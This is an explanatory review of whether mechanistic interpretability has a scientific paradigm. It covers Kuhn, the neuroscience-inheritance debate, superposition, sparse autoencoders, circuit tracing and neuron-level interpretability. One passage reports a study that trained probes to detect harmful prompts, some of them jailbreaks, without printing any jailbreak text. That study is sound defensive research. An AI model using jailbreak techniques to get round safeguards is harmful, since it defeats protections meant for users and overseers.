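# Is mechanistic interpretability still pre-paradigmatic, and what would a mature paradigm be?

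## What "paradigm" and "mechanistic" mean, and whether the field inherited a paradigm from neuroscience

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by finding the parts inside it and working out how they act together. A network consists of small units called neurons, each of which outputs one number for each input. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers fixed by training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Researchers can read all of these numbers but usually can't explain what they do. Such an explanation usually takes the form of a circuit, which is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described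 a circuit that lets a language model continue the string ABABA with a B. It combines two kinds of attention head, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. One kind locates an earlier A, and the other picks up the letter that followed it.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) observes that researchers often call the field pre-paradigmatic. Whether that is right depends on what "paradigm" and "mechanistic" mean, and people use both words loosely.

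### Kuhn's terms

The idea of a scientific paradigm comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and his book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn thought that a science starts in a pre-paradigm period, with no agreed theory or body of fact, in which rival schools each argue from their own foundations. Optics before Newton was one of his examples. At some point most researchers settle on a paradigm, meaning the concepts, theories, methods and standards of good work that a field shares. They then stop arguing about foundations and solve puzzles within the paradigm, which Kuhn called normal science. He called results that don't fit the paradigm anomalies. When enough of them accumulate, the field enters a crisis, in which researchers question its basic assumptions and turn to philosophy. The crisis ends when they move to a new paradigm that handles the anomalies better,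 and normal science resumes.

A pre-paradigm period and a crisis look much alike from outside, because researchers argue over fundamentals in both. We can tell them apart only by the field's history, since a crisis follows a period in which researchers solved puzzles within a shared paradigm.

After readers complained that Kuhn used "paradigm" for too many things, he distinguished two meanings in a 1969 postscript. One is a shared framework, and the other is a model solution, a solved problem such as the motion of a pendulum, which students work through and then imitate on new problems. Kuhn thought the second meaning was deeper. He argued that scientists who have learned from the same examples can work alike even if they could not agree on how to define their main terms.

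For interpretability, we can therefore check whether researchers share a basic unit into which they divide a network, a method for finding it, and a standard for deciding whether an explanation is correct. A good model solution would largely settle all three, because anyone who copies it adopts its unit, method and standard.

### What makes interpretability "mechanistic"

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four uses of "mechanistic". The strictest comes from the theory of causation, where a mechanism is a function that turns some variables (the causes) into others (the effects). Research is mechanistic in this sense when it finds causal mechanisms inside a network that explain some or all of the path from input to output. Testing only a model's answers does not qualify, because it does not examine the network's internals. Observing that an activation tends to be high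 on certain inputs does not qualify either, because this shows only a correlation.

Philosophers of science have a similar notion. For Williams and colleagues, a mechanism is a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces or maintains a phenomenon, and describing one is valuable because it shows what to change to get a different result. *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) gives the example of CLIP, an image model that had learned to match pictures from the internet with the text that accompanied them. When researchers stuck a written label on an apple, CLIP classified the picture by the label. Researchers explained this by finding neurons inside the model that respond to both images and text. A method that highlights the label as the influential part of the picture does not explain why the model relied on it.

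The other three uses are looser, and a linear probe illustrates how much they differ. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as the tense of a sentence, from a network's activations.

| Use of "mechanistic" | What it covers | Does a plain linear probe count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside the network | No |
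| Broad technical | Any description of a model's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work from one community, which grew up around the circuits research of Chris Olah | Only if its authors belong to that community |
| Broad cultural | All research on interpreting AI, language models above all | Yes |

The probe fails the strict test because a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Early probing experiments sometimes failed to show even that. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that, without proper controls, many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat a plain probe as a decoding tool that becomes mechanistic once researchers alter the network along the direction it found and test the effect. Many people skip that condition,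 and according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), researchers now often class probing as a mechanistic method although it is older than the field's name.

Some researchers have instead asked for a complete causal pathway from input to output. That standard would exclude most of the field's early work. The ABABA circuit would not meet it, because its discoverers did not explain how the model recognises a repeating pair or how it turns what it has found into a prediction.

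By 2026, "mechanistic interpretability" was used loosely. *What did "scheming" and "mech interp" mean pre-2023?* defined it as any technique that looks at weights or activations to understand a model's behaviour, following a deliberately broad definition from Google DeepMind's interpretability team in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In the same year, Barez and colleagues' definition still required intervention, while *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) noted that the community has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

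### Two communities

The cultural uses exist because two groups came to study the same models. Saphra and Wiegreffe date the older group to about 2016, when researchers in natural language processing began publishing analyses of how neural networks handle linguistic structure. The group's workshop, BlackboxNLP, first met in 2018, and by 2020 the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics had a track for the subject. By then the group had used probes, attention maps, single-neuron studies and word-vector arithmetic, and had published criticisms of most of these methods.

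Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles on image models that began in March 2020. He meant it to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a classification. Saliency maps dominated interpretability in computer vision at the time, but doubts about them were growing. The programme was new to that field. Researchers from the Circuits thread then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models, where others had been pursuing similar goals with similar methods for years.

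The two groups hardly met. Many of the newcomers came from outside language processing, or from outside machine learning. They joined because they believed that language models posed an existential risk, which better understanding could reduce. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the wider AI safety community opposed publishing because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities.

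When the two groups came into contact, the older one was annoyed. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained in 2023 that a new paper ignored about five years of work on its topic. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". In 2022 Neel Nanda, a leading figure among the newcomers, wrote a guide to the field that attributed activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a network into another to see what changes, to a paper of that year. Two groups had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

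Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older community, so this is one side's account, though the dates are easy to check. It offers evidence both for and against a shared paradigm in Kuhn's sense. Groups that study the same models without reading each other's work are not one scientific community working in a shared framework. They were also repeating the same arguments, about correlation versus causation and simple features versus complex subnetworks, which sounds like a pre-paradigm period. But the complaint about rediscovery is persuasive only because both groups had arrived at much the same methods.

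### The inheritance argument

Interpretability researchers may keep arriving at the same methods because they share a source. Lee Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (June 2025) traces almost all of the field's concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution to computational neuroscience and connectionism, the tradition that models the mind with networks of simple units. Sharkey defines a paradigm as a distinct set of these three things. Since computational neuroscience and connectionism have a paradigm, Sharkey concludes that interpretability has had one from the start and was never pre-paradigmatic.

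Sharkey devotes most of the argument to showing this inheritance. Interpretability took from the older tradition the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can spread over many neurons, that several representations can overlap in the same neurons, and that abstract representations build on simpler ones. The methods are also similar. Interpretability researchers collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, much as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with neurons in the visual system in 1959. They disable parts of a network, as neuroscientists burn or cool parts of a brain. Sharkey thinks the two fields even share standards for what counts as a notable result. Neuroscientists became known for finding a human neuron that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston, and interpretability researchers later reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in an artificial network.

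Readers of the post disputed each step. One with a background in neuroscience pointed out that turning part of a system up or down is the most basic experiment in almost any science, so its use in both fields is weak evidence that one inherited it from the other. Kästner and Crook unintentionally support this point. They also want interpretability to borrow neuroscience's strategies, but the ones they list (decompose the system, assign functions to its parts, manipulate them experimentally) come from the life sciences at large. The same reader found some similarities more telling, such as the habit of reducing activity to a few dimensions and looking for cycles in the result.

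The reader has more serious doubts about the concepts, and thinks calling them neuroscience is a stretch. Most date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when psychology, neuroscience and AI mixed freely and Geoffrey Hinton could work for a time in a psychology department. It is also unclear how much the theoretical advances of computational neuroscience after 1990 contributed. Sharkey's label includes connectionism, which weakens the objection about origins. But including connectionism also makes it harder to believe that the parent field was one science with one paradigm, which Sharkey asserts without a separate argument.

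Sharkey's own history of the field raises another difficulty for the claim that it inherited a paradigm from neuroscience. The post describes smaller paradigms, called waves, within the inherited one. The first ran from about 2012 to 2021 and broke down over polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The second, built on the hypothesis of superposition and on sparse autoencoders, had in Sharkey's view reached its own crisis by 2025. But neuroscientists had been reporting neurons with mixed responses since perhaps 1998, so people trained in their paradigm would have expected to find such neurons in artificial networks. Interpretability researchers were stuck on them for years, which Sharkey calls a curious deviation. The field seems to have borrowed from neuroscience piecemeal, and sometimes late, rather than developed within its paradigm.

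The remaining objection concerns the definition of "pre-paradigmatic". Adam Shai, replying to the post, guessed that people who use the word mostly mean that the field has no good paradigm yet, and another commenter wanted to keep the word for exactly that condition. Sharkey does not dispute that the field lacks a good paradigm. In the post, Sharkey regrets the inheritance because computational neuroscience has made slow progress, and suggests that parameter decomposition, a method from Sharkey's own team, might supply part of a replacement. On this point, the two sides differ mainly over whether "pre-paradigmatic" can describe a field that has a paradigm but not a good one.

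Sharkey also concedes that the answer depends on whether one treats neuroscience or machine learning as the parent field. As part of machine learning, interpretability "could very validly be said to be pre-paradigmatic", since it has had to fight for recognition there and is still establishing an agreed set of facts, concepts and practices. Sharkey prefers the neuroscience view because of personal background and calls the choice subjective.

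The claim that the field shares a set of ideas survives. Nearly everyone in it talks about representations and tests them by intervening, which goes some way towards a shared method. It does much less to provide a shared standard of correctness, because the standard behind the Aniston neuron is only that a unit appears to take part in something interesting. An editor can use that to decide whether a finding is worth publishing, but it doesn't establish whether the interpretation is right.

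### Testing the inherited methods on a chip

Eight years earlier, Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, had tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers understand completely. The machine was the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, in Atari's early games console. An earlier team had photographed the silicon and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip and record everything in it. They treated the chip as an animal, and starting up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as its three behaviours.

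One experiment copied a lesion study by removing transistors one at a time and checking whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, so a careless investigator could have concluded that the chip contained a *Donkey Kong* transistor. That would be wrong, because the transistors implement small functions, such as parts of an adder, that are not specific to any game.

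They then treated each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse and plotted how often a transistor fired against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors showed the kind of strong tuning that neuroscientists look for in neurons. Jonas and Kording published five of these curves, knowing that none of the five transistors was directly related to the pixel's brightness.

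Other methods came closer. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers, the chip's small internal stores, affect the accumulator, where results collect, but in *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the opposite direction. When the researchers compressed all the activity into six underlying signals, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory.

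All of this structure was real, but none of it led to what a student of computing learns about a processor, which is that it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and sends the contents of registers through an arithmetic unit. That unit is made of adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. More data would not have helped, since Jonas and Kording already had all of it.

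Interpretability researchers use close relatives of these methods, and one reader of Sharkey's post brought up the chip study as a warning, though the parallel is imperfect. Jonas and Kording blamed part of the failure on their choice to study games, which use many functions at once. They thought the lesions could have told them more if they had been able to make the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation. Researchers can come much nearer to this with a language model, by writing inputs such as ABABA that call for one narrow task. But no textbook gives the right answer for a language model, so a false lead like the *Donkey Kong* transistor would be harder to expose.

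### What the field says it has not agreed on

Five months before the inheritance argument, Sharkey led a review that comes close to a joint statement by the field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has 29 authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and several smaller organisations and universities. It is a synthesis and need not match the view of any one of them. It uses "mechanistic" for work on the mechanisms by which networks generalise, and divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: breaking it into components, describing what each component does, and testing the description.

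Researchers disagree even about the first step, dividing a network into components. Individual neurons are unsuitable because many are polysemantic. Attention heads have the same problem, and some representations seem to extend over several layers. The most popular alternative in early 2025 was to use sparse autoencoders and similar tools to look for features, the properties of the input that a network is thought to represent. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that satisfying formal definitions of a feature are "elusive", and it leaves open whether superposition, the hypothesis behind those tools, is true or merely useful. Attempts to build on the mathematics of causation had not produced an agreed set of basic units either.

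On Kuhn's account, researchers can share a paradigm without being able to define its terms, so the missing definition does not settle whether the field has one. The review itself acknowledges that confused concepts can be useful in practice. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network. Biologists study molecules, cells, organs and ecosystems, and none of these is the one truly mechanistic level. The right choice depends on what the investigator wants to explain or control. This is a good reason not to require a mature science to have a single unit of analysis. Still, biologists who work at different levels largely agree on what a cell is, while interpretability researchers have no comparable agreement about features.

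The review also does not settle what success would be. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, "or to accomplish other practical goals". These demands are very different, since steering a model away from one unwanted behaviour would satisfy the definition, and so would a theory that predicted all its answers.

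## Features, superposition and dictionary learning as a candidate paradigm

The programme that Chris Olah and colleagues began at OpenAI and continued at Anthropic is the closest mechanistic interpretability has come to a shared framework of its own. It consists of a chain of claims. A network represents features of its input, such as a curve or Arabic text. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. There are more features than neurons, so the directions overlap. A technique called dictionary learning can still separate them, because only a few features are active at a time. Weights connect the features into circuits that researchers can read as algorithms.

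### From curve detectors to superposition

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out the first version of this candidate paradigm after studying InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They proposed that features are the fundamental unit of networks, that features form circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They called these claims speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, one of which proved badly wrong.

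Their best evidence was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. When they generated images to excite one of these neurons as much as possible, they got curves. When they rotated a photograph that excited one, its activity faded and the next neuron in the family became active. The weights showed how the neurons detected curves: each drew on simpler curve detectors arranged along the shape of its curve. They then set weights by hand to follow this pattern, and the result behaved much like the original. This work was a model solution in Kuhn's sense, because others could apply the same checks to a new feature.

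Other neurons were polysemantic, such as one that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues also found a neuron that detected only cars. The next layer spread its signal over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. They called this superposition and guessed that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs don't appear together, later layers can still separate the two signals.

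In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues found Kuhn's description of pre-paradigmatic fields "eerily reminiscent" of interpretability, because researchers did not agree on what to study, how to study it or how to evaluate the results. They hoped circuits could become a foundation for the field. Following the standard of natural science, they held that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

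### Why sparse features can overlap

Two years later, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a network can learn to store features this way. They trained very small networks to compress a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h and then recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that stores one feature. Multiplying h by the transpose Wᵀ measures how far h points along each direction. The model then adds a learned offset b, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimised the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on features marked as important.

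Suppose there are three features and two dimensions. Three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles, but they can be 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an inner product of −0.5. If b is zero and each active feature equals 1, the network recovers the following.

| Active features | Readout | After ReLU | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
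| First and second | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |

The scheme works perfectly when only one feature is active but fails when two or more are active at once. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, this overlap occurs in about 0.7% of cases. If each is active 50% of the time, it occurs in half of all cases.

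The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and drop the third. When each feature is active 5% of the time, this produces an average squared error of 0.05, compared with about 0.004 for the overlapping arrangement. At 50%, dropping a feature is slightly better, with an error of 0.5 compared with 0.56. Overlap therefore gives a lower error only when features are sparse, meaning rarely active.

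When Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions, it kept only the two most important features if all five were usually active. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU step never stored more features than they had dimensions. Larger networks could store many more extra features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

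In these experiments, Elhage and colleagues built the sparse features into the data. They showed that a network will use superposition if its task consists of many sparse features, but the experiments leave open whether language is such a task. The researchers themselves thought it very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, so finding one does not prove that superposition is present. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explained this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one context and about 0.7 if it fires for two,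 so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features do overlap, researchers need a way to recover them from the activations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation vector x from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, it computes

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

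The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, each of length one, and f lists how strongly each entry is active. E is the matrix that detects the entries, and b and c are learned offsets. Training minimises the average over the data of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many entries or using them strongly. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Because the directions have a fixed length, the autoencoder can't lower the penalty just by scaling f down and D up. Neither term measures whether people can understand the entries or whether the entries affect the network's output, so researchers can use both properties as independent checks.

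Bricken and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors. Their main dictionary had 4,096 entries. One responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the entry was active. Switching it off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron had the same function. The dictionary for a second model, trained from a different random start, had a closely matching entry.

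They had chosen that example because it was easy to test. To judge the typical entry, one of the team scored a random sample of dictionary entries and neurons for interpretability, on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were which. The median was 12 for the entries and 0 for the neurons. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the benefit the layer brings to its predictions. A dictionary of 131,072 entries raised this to 94.5%. They also ran the method on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Many of the resulting entries responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. This suggests that the richer structure in the trained model came from what it had learned and not just from patterns in text.

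*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) presented the same approach, developed independently of Anthropic. By mid-2024, researchers were applying it to models with billions of parameters.

### Circuit tracing

The programme's most ambitious results came in March 2025, when Anthropic linked dictionary entries into circuits inside a commercial model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to imitate a computation instead of rebuilding activations. It reads the residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to) at a given layer and predicts what the neurons will output at that layer and later ones. The researchers then replaced the neurons with the transcoder's units to obtain a "replacement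 model".

On prompts that an 18-layer network got right with less than 80% confidence, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's 50% of the time. To study one prompt, the researchers add correction terms for the remaining difference and hold fixed the original's attention patterns, which determine what information moves between positions in the text. They can then calculate how much each unit contributes to the next and draw the result as an attribution graph. The corrections make the output match the original's exactly, but the mechanism might still differ, so the researchers treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the original model.

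Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a more direct path. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

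They also asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Interventions on these features changed the likely final word, but only when made at the line break. This is good evidence of planning, though they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

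Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because attention is held fixed, a graph can show what information moved but not why the model moved it. Each graph also explains only one prompt. To explain the model in general, researchers would have to read the weights between features directly, but overlapping feature directions create many connections that serve no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, called these connections a central obstacle and wrote that avoiding them was the main reason for studying single prompts.

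### Trouble with the unit

The first anomaly is in the definition of "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second, a property that people understand, excludes anything a network discovers before we do, such as an unknown chemical regularity in proteins. They settled on the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admitted that this definition was slightly circular, and it is hard to check in a given network because the test requires a larger one. Ameisen and colleagues use "feature" for the transcoder's own units, so the word now refers both to what a network represents and to what the tool produces.

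Elhage and colleagues had already argued that it would be a mistake to commit to a definition of a feature too early. That is reasonable for a young field, but it leaves researchers without a way to tell whether a dictionary has found the right features, and larger dictionaries keep producing different ones. In a dictionary with 512 entries, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of encoding data as strings of characters. They found three in a dictionary with 4,096 entries and many more in one with 16,384. They saw this effect, called feature splitting, as a difference in resolution, with a small dictionary summarising what a large one shows in detail. The detail could be informative, because one of the three base64 entries responded to strings that encode ordinary text, a distinction nobody had been looking for.

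The resolution view would be more convincing if larger dictionaries converged on a set of smallest parts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this by training a second sparse autoencoder on the dictionary directions of the first. An entry for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that researchers should either look for basic units with other methods or choose the dictionary size that suits their task.

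Absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is worse for anyone who relies on an entry's label. Suppose one entry marks words beginning with S and another marks the word "short". The sparsity penalty is lower if the entry for "short" also carries the information about its first letter, so the general entry does not activate on that word. The general entry then looks like a detector for words beginning with S but misses some of them unpredictably. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* argues from splitting and absorption that sparsity may be the wrong thing to optimise. Defenders can point to Matryoshka autoencoders, which substantially reduced absorption with a fairly small change to the training loss.

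Some features also don't seem to be single directions. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Some earlier counterexamples did not hold up. A network trained on the board game Othello seemed to represent the state of the board non-linearly, until Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that the representation was linear if one described each piece as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. The circle is harder to reduce to single directions, because two directions can describe it but neither is a meaningful feature by itself. Researchers also have no general method for deciding which directions belong together.

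### Tests against simpler methods

These problems would matter less if the dictionaries were clearly useful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open model. The baseline was a linear probe trained on the same layer's activations.

They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, wording designed to get round a model's safeguards, and the test jailbreaks did not appear in training. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous-sounding text into capitals. The team expected probes built on a few dictionary entries to do better on the unfamiliar test prompts, because they would have less opportunity to fit accidental patterns.

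Instead, the plain linear probe did better, scoring above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A probe that used a single dictionary entry couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 entries could fit it, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction also scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than the plain probe, so the reconstruction had discarded some of the relevant information.

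Smith and colleagues cautioned that harmful intent may not be one of the model's basic concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no short description of it. The autoencoder had also helped them improve the training data for the probe that outperformed it. One of the autoencoder's most predictive entries responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and the team corrected the data before running the comparison. They nevertheless made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

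In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) similarly found, across many datasets, that adding sparse autoencoders to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. The autoencoders exposed faulty data, including many wrong labels in a grammaticality benchmark, but simpler methods could also find these faults. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers wrote that promising gains had repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

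Researchers have successfully used dictionary entries to remove bias from a classifier, to find misaligned features in a model trained to predict human preferences, and to stop a model from producing a certain kind of code. Kantamneni and colleagues objected that each of these studies examines one example in detail, and that their baselines vary in quality.

A probe needs labelled examples of a concept that someone already has in mind, while a dictionary might reveal one that nobody thought to label. The comparisons mostly test detection of known concepts, where probes have a natural advantage, so they are weak evidence against using dictionaries for exploration, and the question-mark entry is evidence in favour of that use. The comparisons are stronger evidence against the claim that current dictionaries list the concepts a model uses. If the dictionaries did, a few entries should have captured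 harmful intent, unless the model has no simple representation of it.

### A framework without an agreed standard

By 2025 the programme had a unit, the feature, though it was poorly defined, and a method, which was to train a sparse dictionary and then intervene on its entries. A paradigm needs both. The programme also had model solutions that other groups copied. Anthropic released its circuit-tracing tools in May 2025, and the company Goodfire largely followed the published method in its *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues then brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organisations to replicate and extend the work. This repetition of exemplary results by rival laboratories resembles Kuhn's normal science, although in 2026 some researchers disputed the premise that neurons are unreadable.

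Researchers did not share a standard of success. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of a good dictionary and found none they trusted more than human judgement. Lindsey and colleagues held that the best test of a method is the discoveries it makes possible, as with a microscope. Smith and colleagues thought that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they beat simpler methods. The rhyming couplet finding is a success for the programme if the test is discovery, but it counts for little if the test is beating simpler methods. In 2026 Barez and colleagues still described the field's standards as evolving, and proposed a common evaluation framework with five dimensions.

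## Rival answers on the basic unit and on what makes an explanation correct

Researchers train sparse dictionaries because they believe that individual neurons are unreadable. Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, rejected that premise in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), despite having co-written *Zoom In*, the source of the best-known evidence for it. In what Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that the field misread its main examples. If so, researchers can do "rapid normal science" on neurons directly, without first training a second network to untangle them.

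### The return to neurons

The most famous example was the neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, which both have. Gao Yunyi (2026) reports in the Chinese-language article *Overturning Everything!* that fox faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat also excite the neuron, while round things suppress it. The original researchers had relied on images synthesised to excite it as much as possible. The network's training data contain so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these images. Cammarata's team kept the synthesis closer to the way real photographs excite the neuron, and also looked at what suppressed it.

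The example that introduced superposition was a circuit that seemed to spread a car signal across dog neurons, from which later layers could recover it. Cammarata found that nothing later in the network reads that combination of neurons. According to Gao, the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, and the signal continues into separate circuits for cars and dogs. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of the kind *Zoom In* described.

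Two misread examples don't show that other neurons are readable, so Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost no neuron in the original network's last layer had made sense, but in the retrained one 99–100% were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small ones a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while in the large ones separate neurons covered specific kinds. Under the superposition hypothesis, neurons in a small network should instead combine unrelated things.

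In a more extreme test, Cammarata cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Gao reports that the ten neurons were still readable but each covered more. One neuron detected the curves that had previously taken ten. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because overlap in the toy models of superposition helped only with features that are rarely active, and curves appear in most photographs. The car neurons are a better test because cars are rarer.

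Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with something it already detects and expands its range in small steps during training. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last steps would call the neuron polysemantic. One worry is that a patient researcher can find a chain of small steps between almost any two things. Watching neurons change during training, as Cammarata has done, partly guards against this because the steps then have to appear in the right order.

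For language models, the essay relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The audit treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and the team did not yet understand the other 2–4%. Three years earlier, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The new figures depend on how weak an activation researchers include and what they count as one job. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to steam engines. Cammarata warns against treating the percentages as precise, but kept them partly because early reviewers felt unanchored without a number.

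In November, Goodfire published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strongest activations, which were also the easiest to describe.

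AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using the description, a second model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activate the neuron from random text. It also predicted strong activations token by token, well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The descriptions also helped a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

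The 95% score is the least impressive of these results, because a description such as "mentions of Colorado" easily separates passages about Colorado from random ones, even if it misses another of the neuron's meanings. The team found a Colorado neuron with a rare second role involving tornadoes, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

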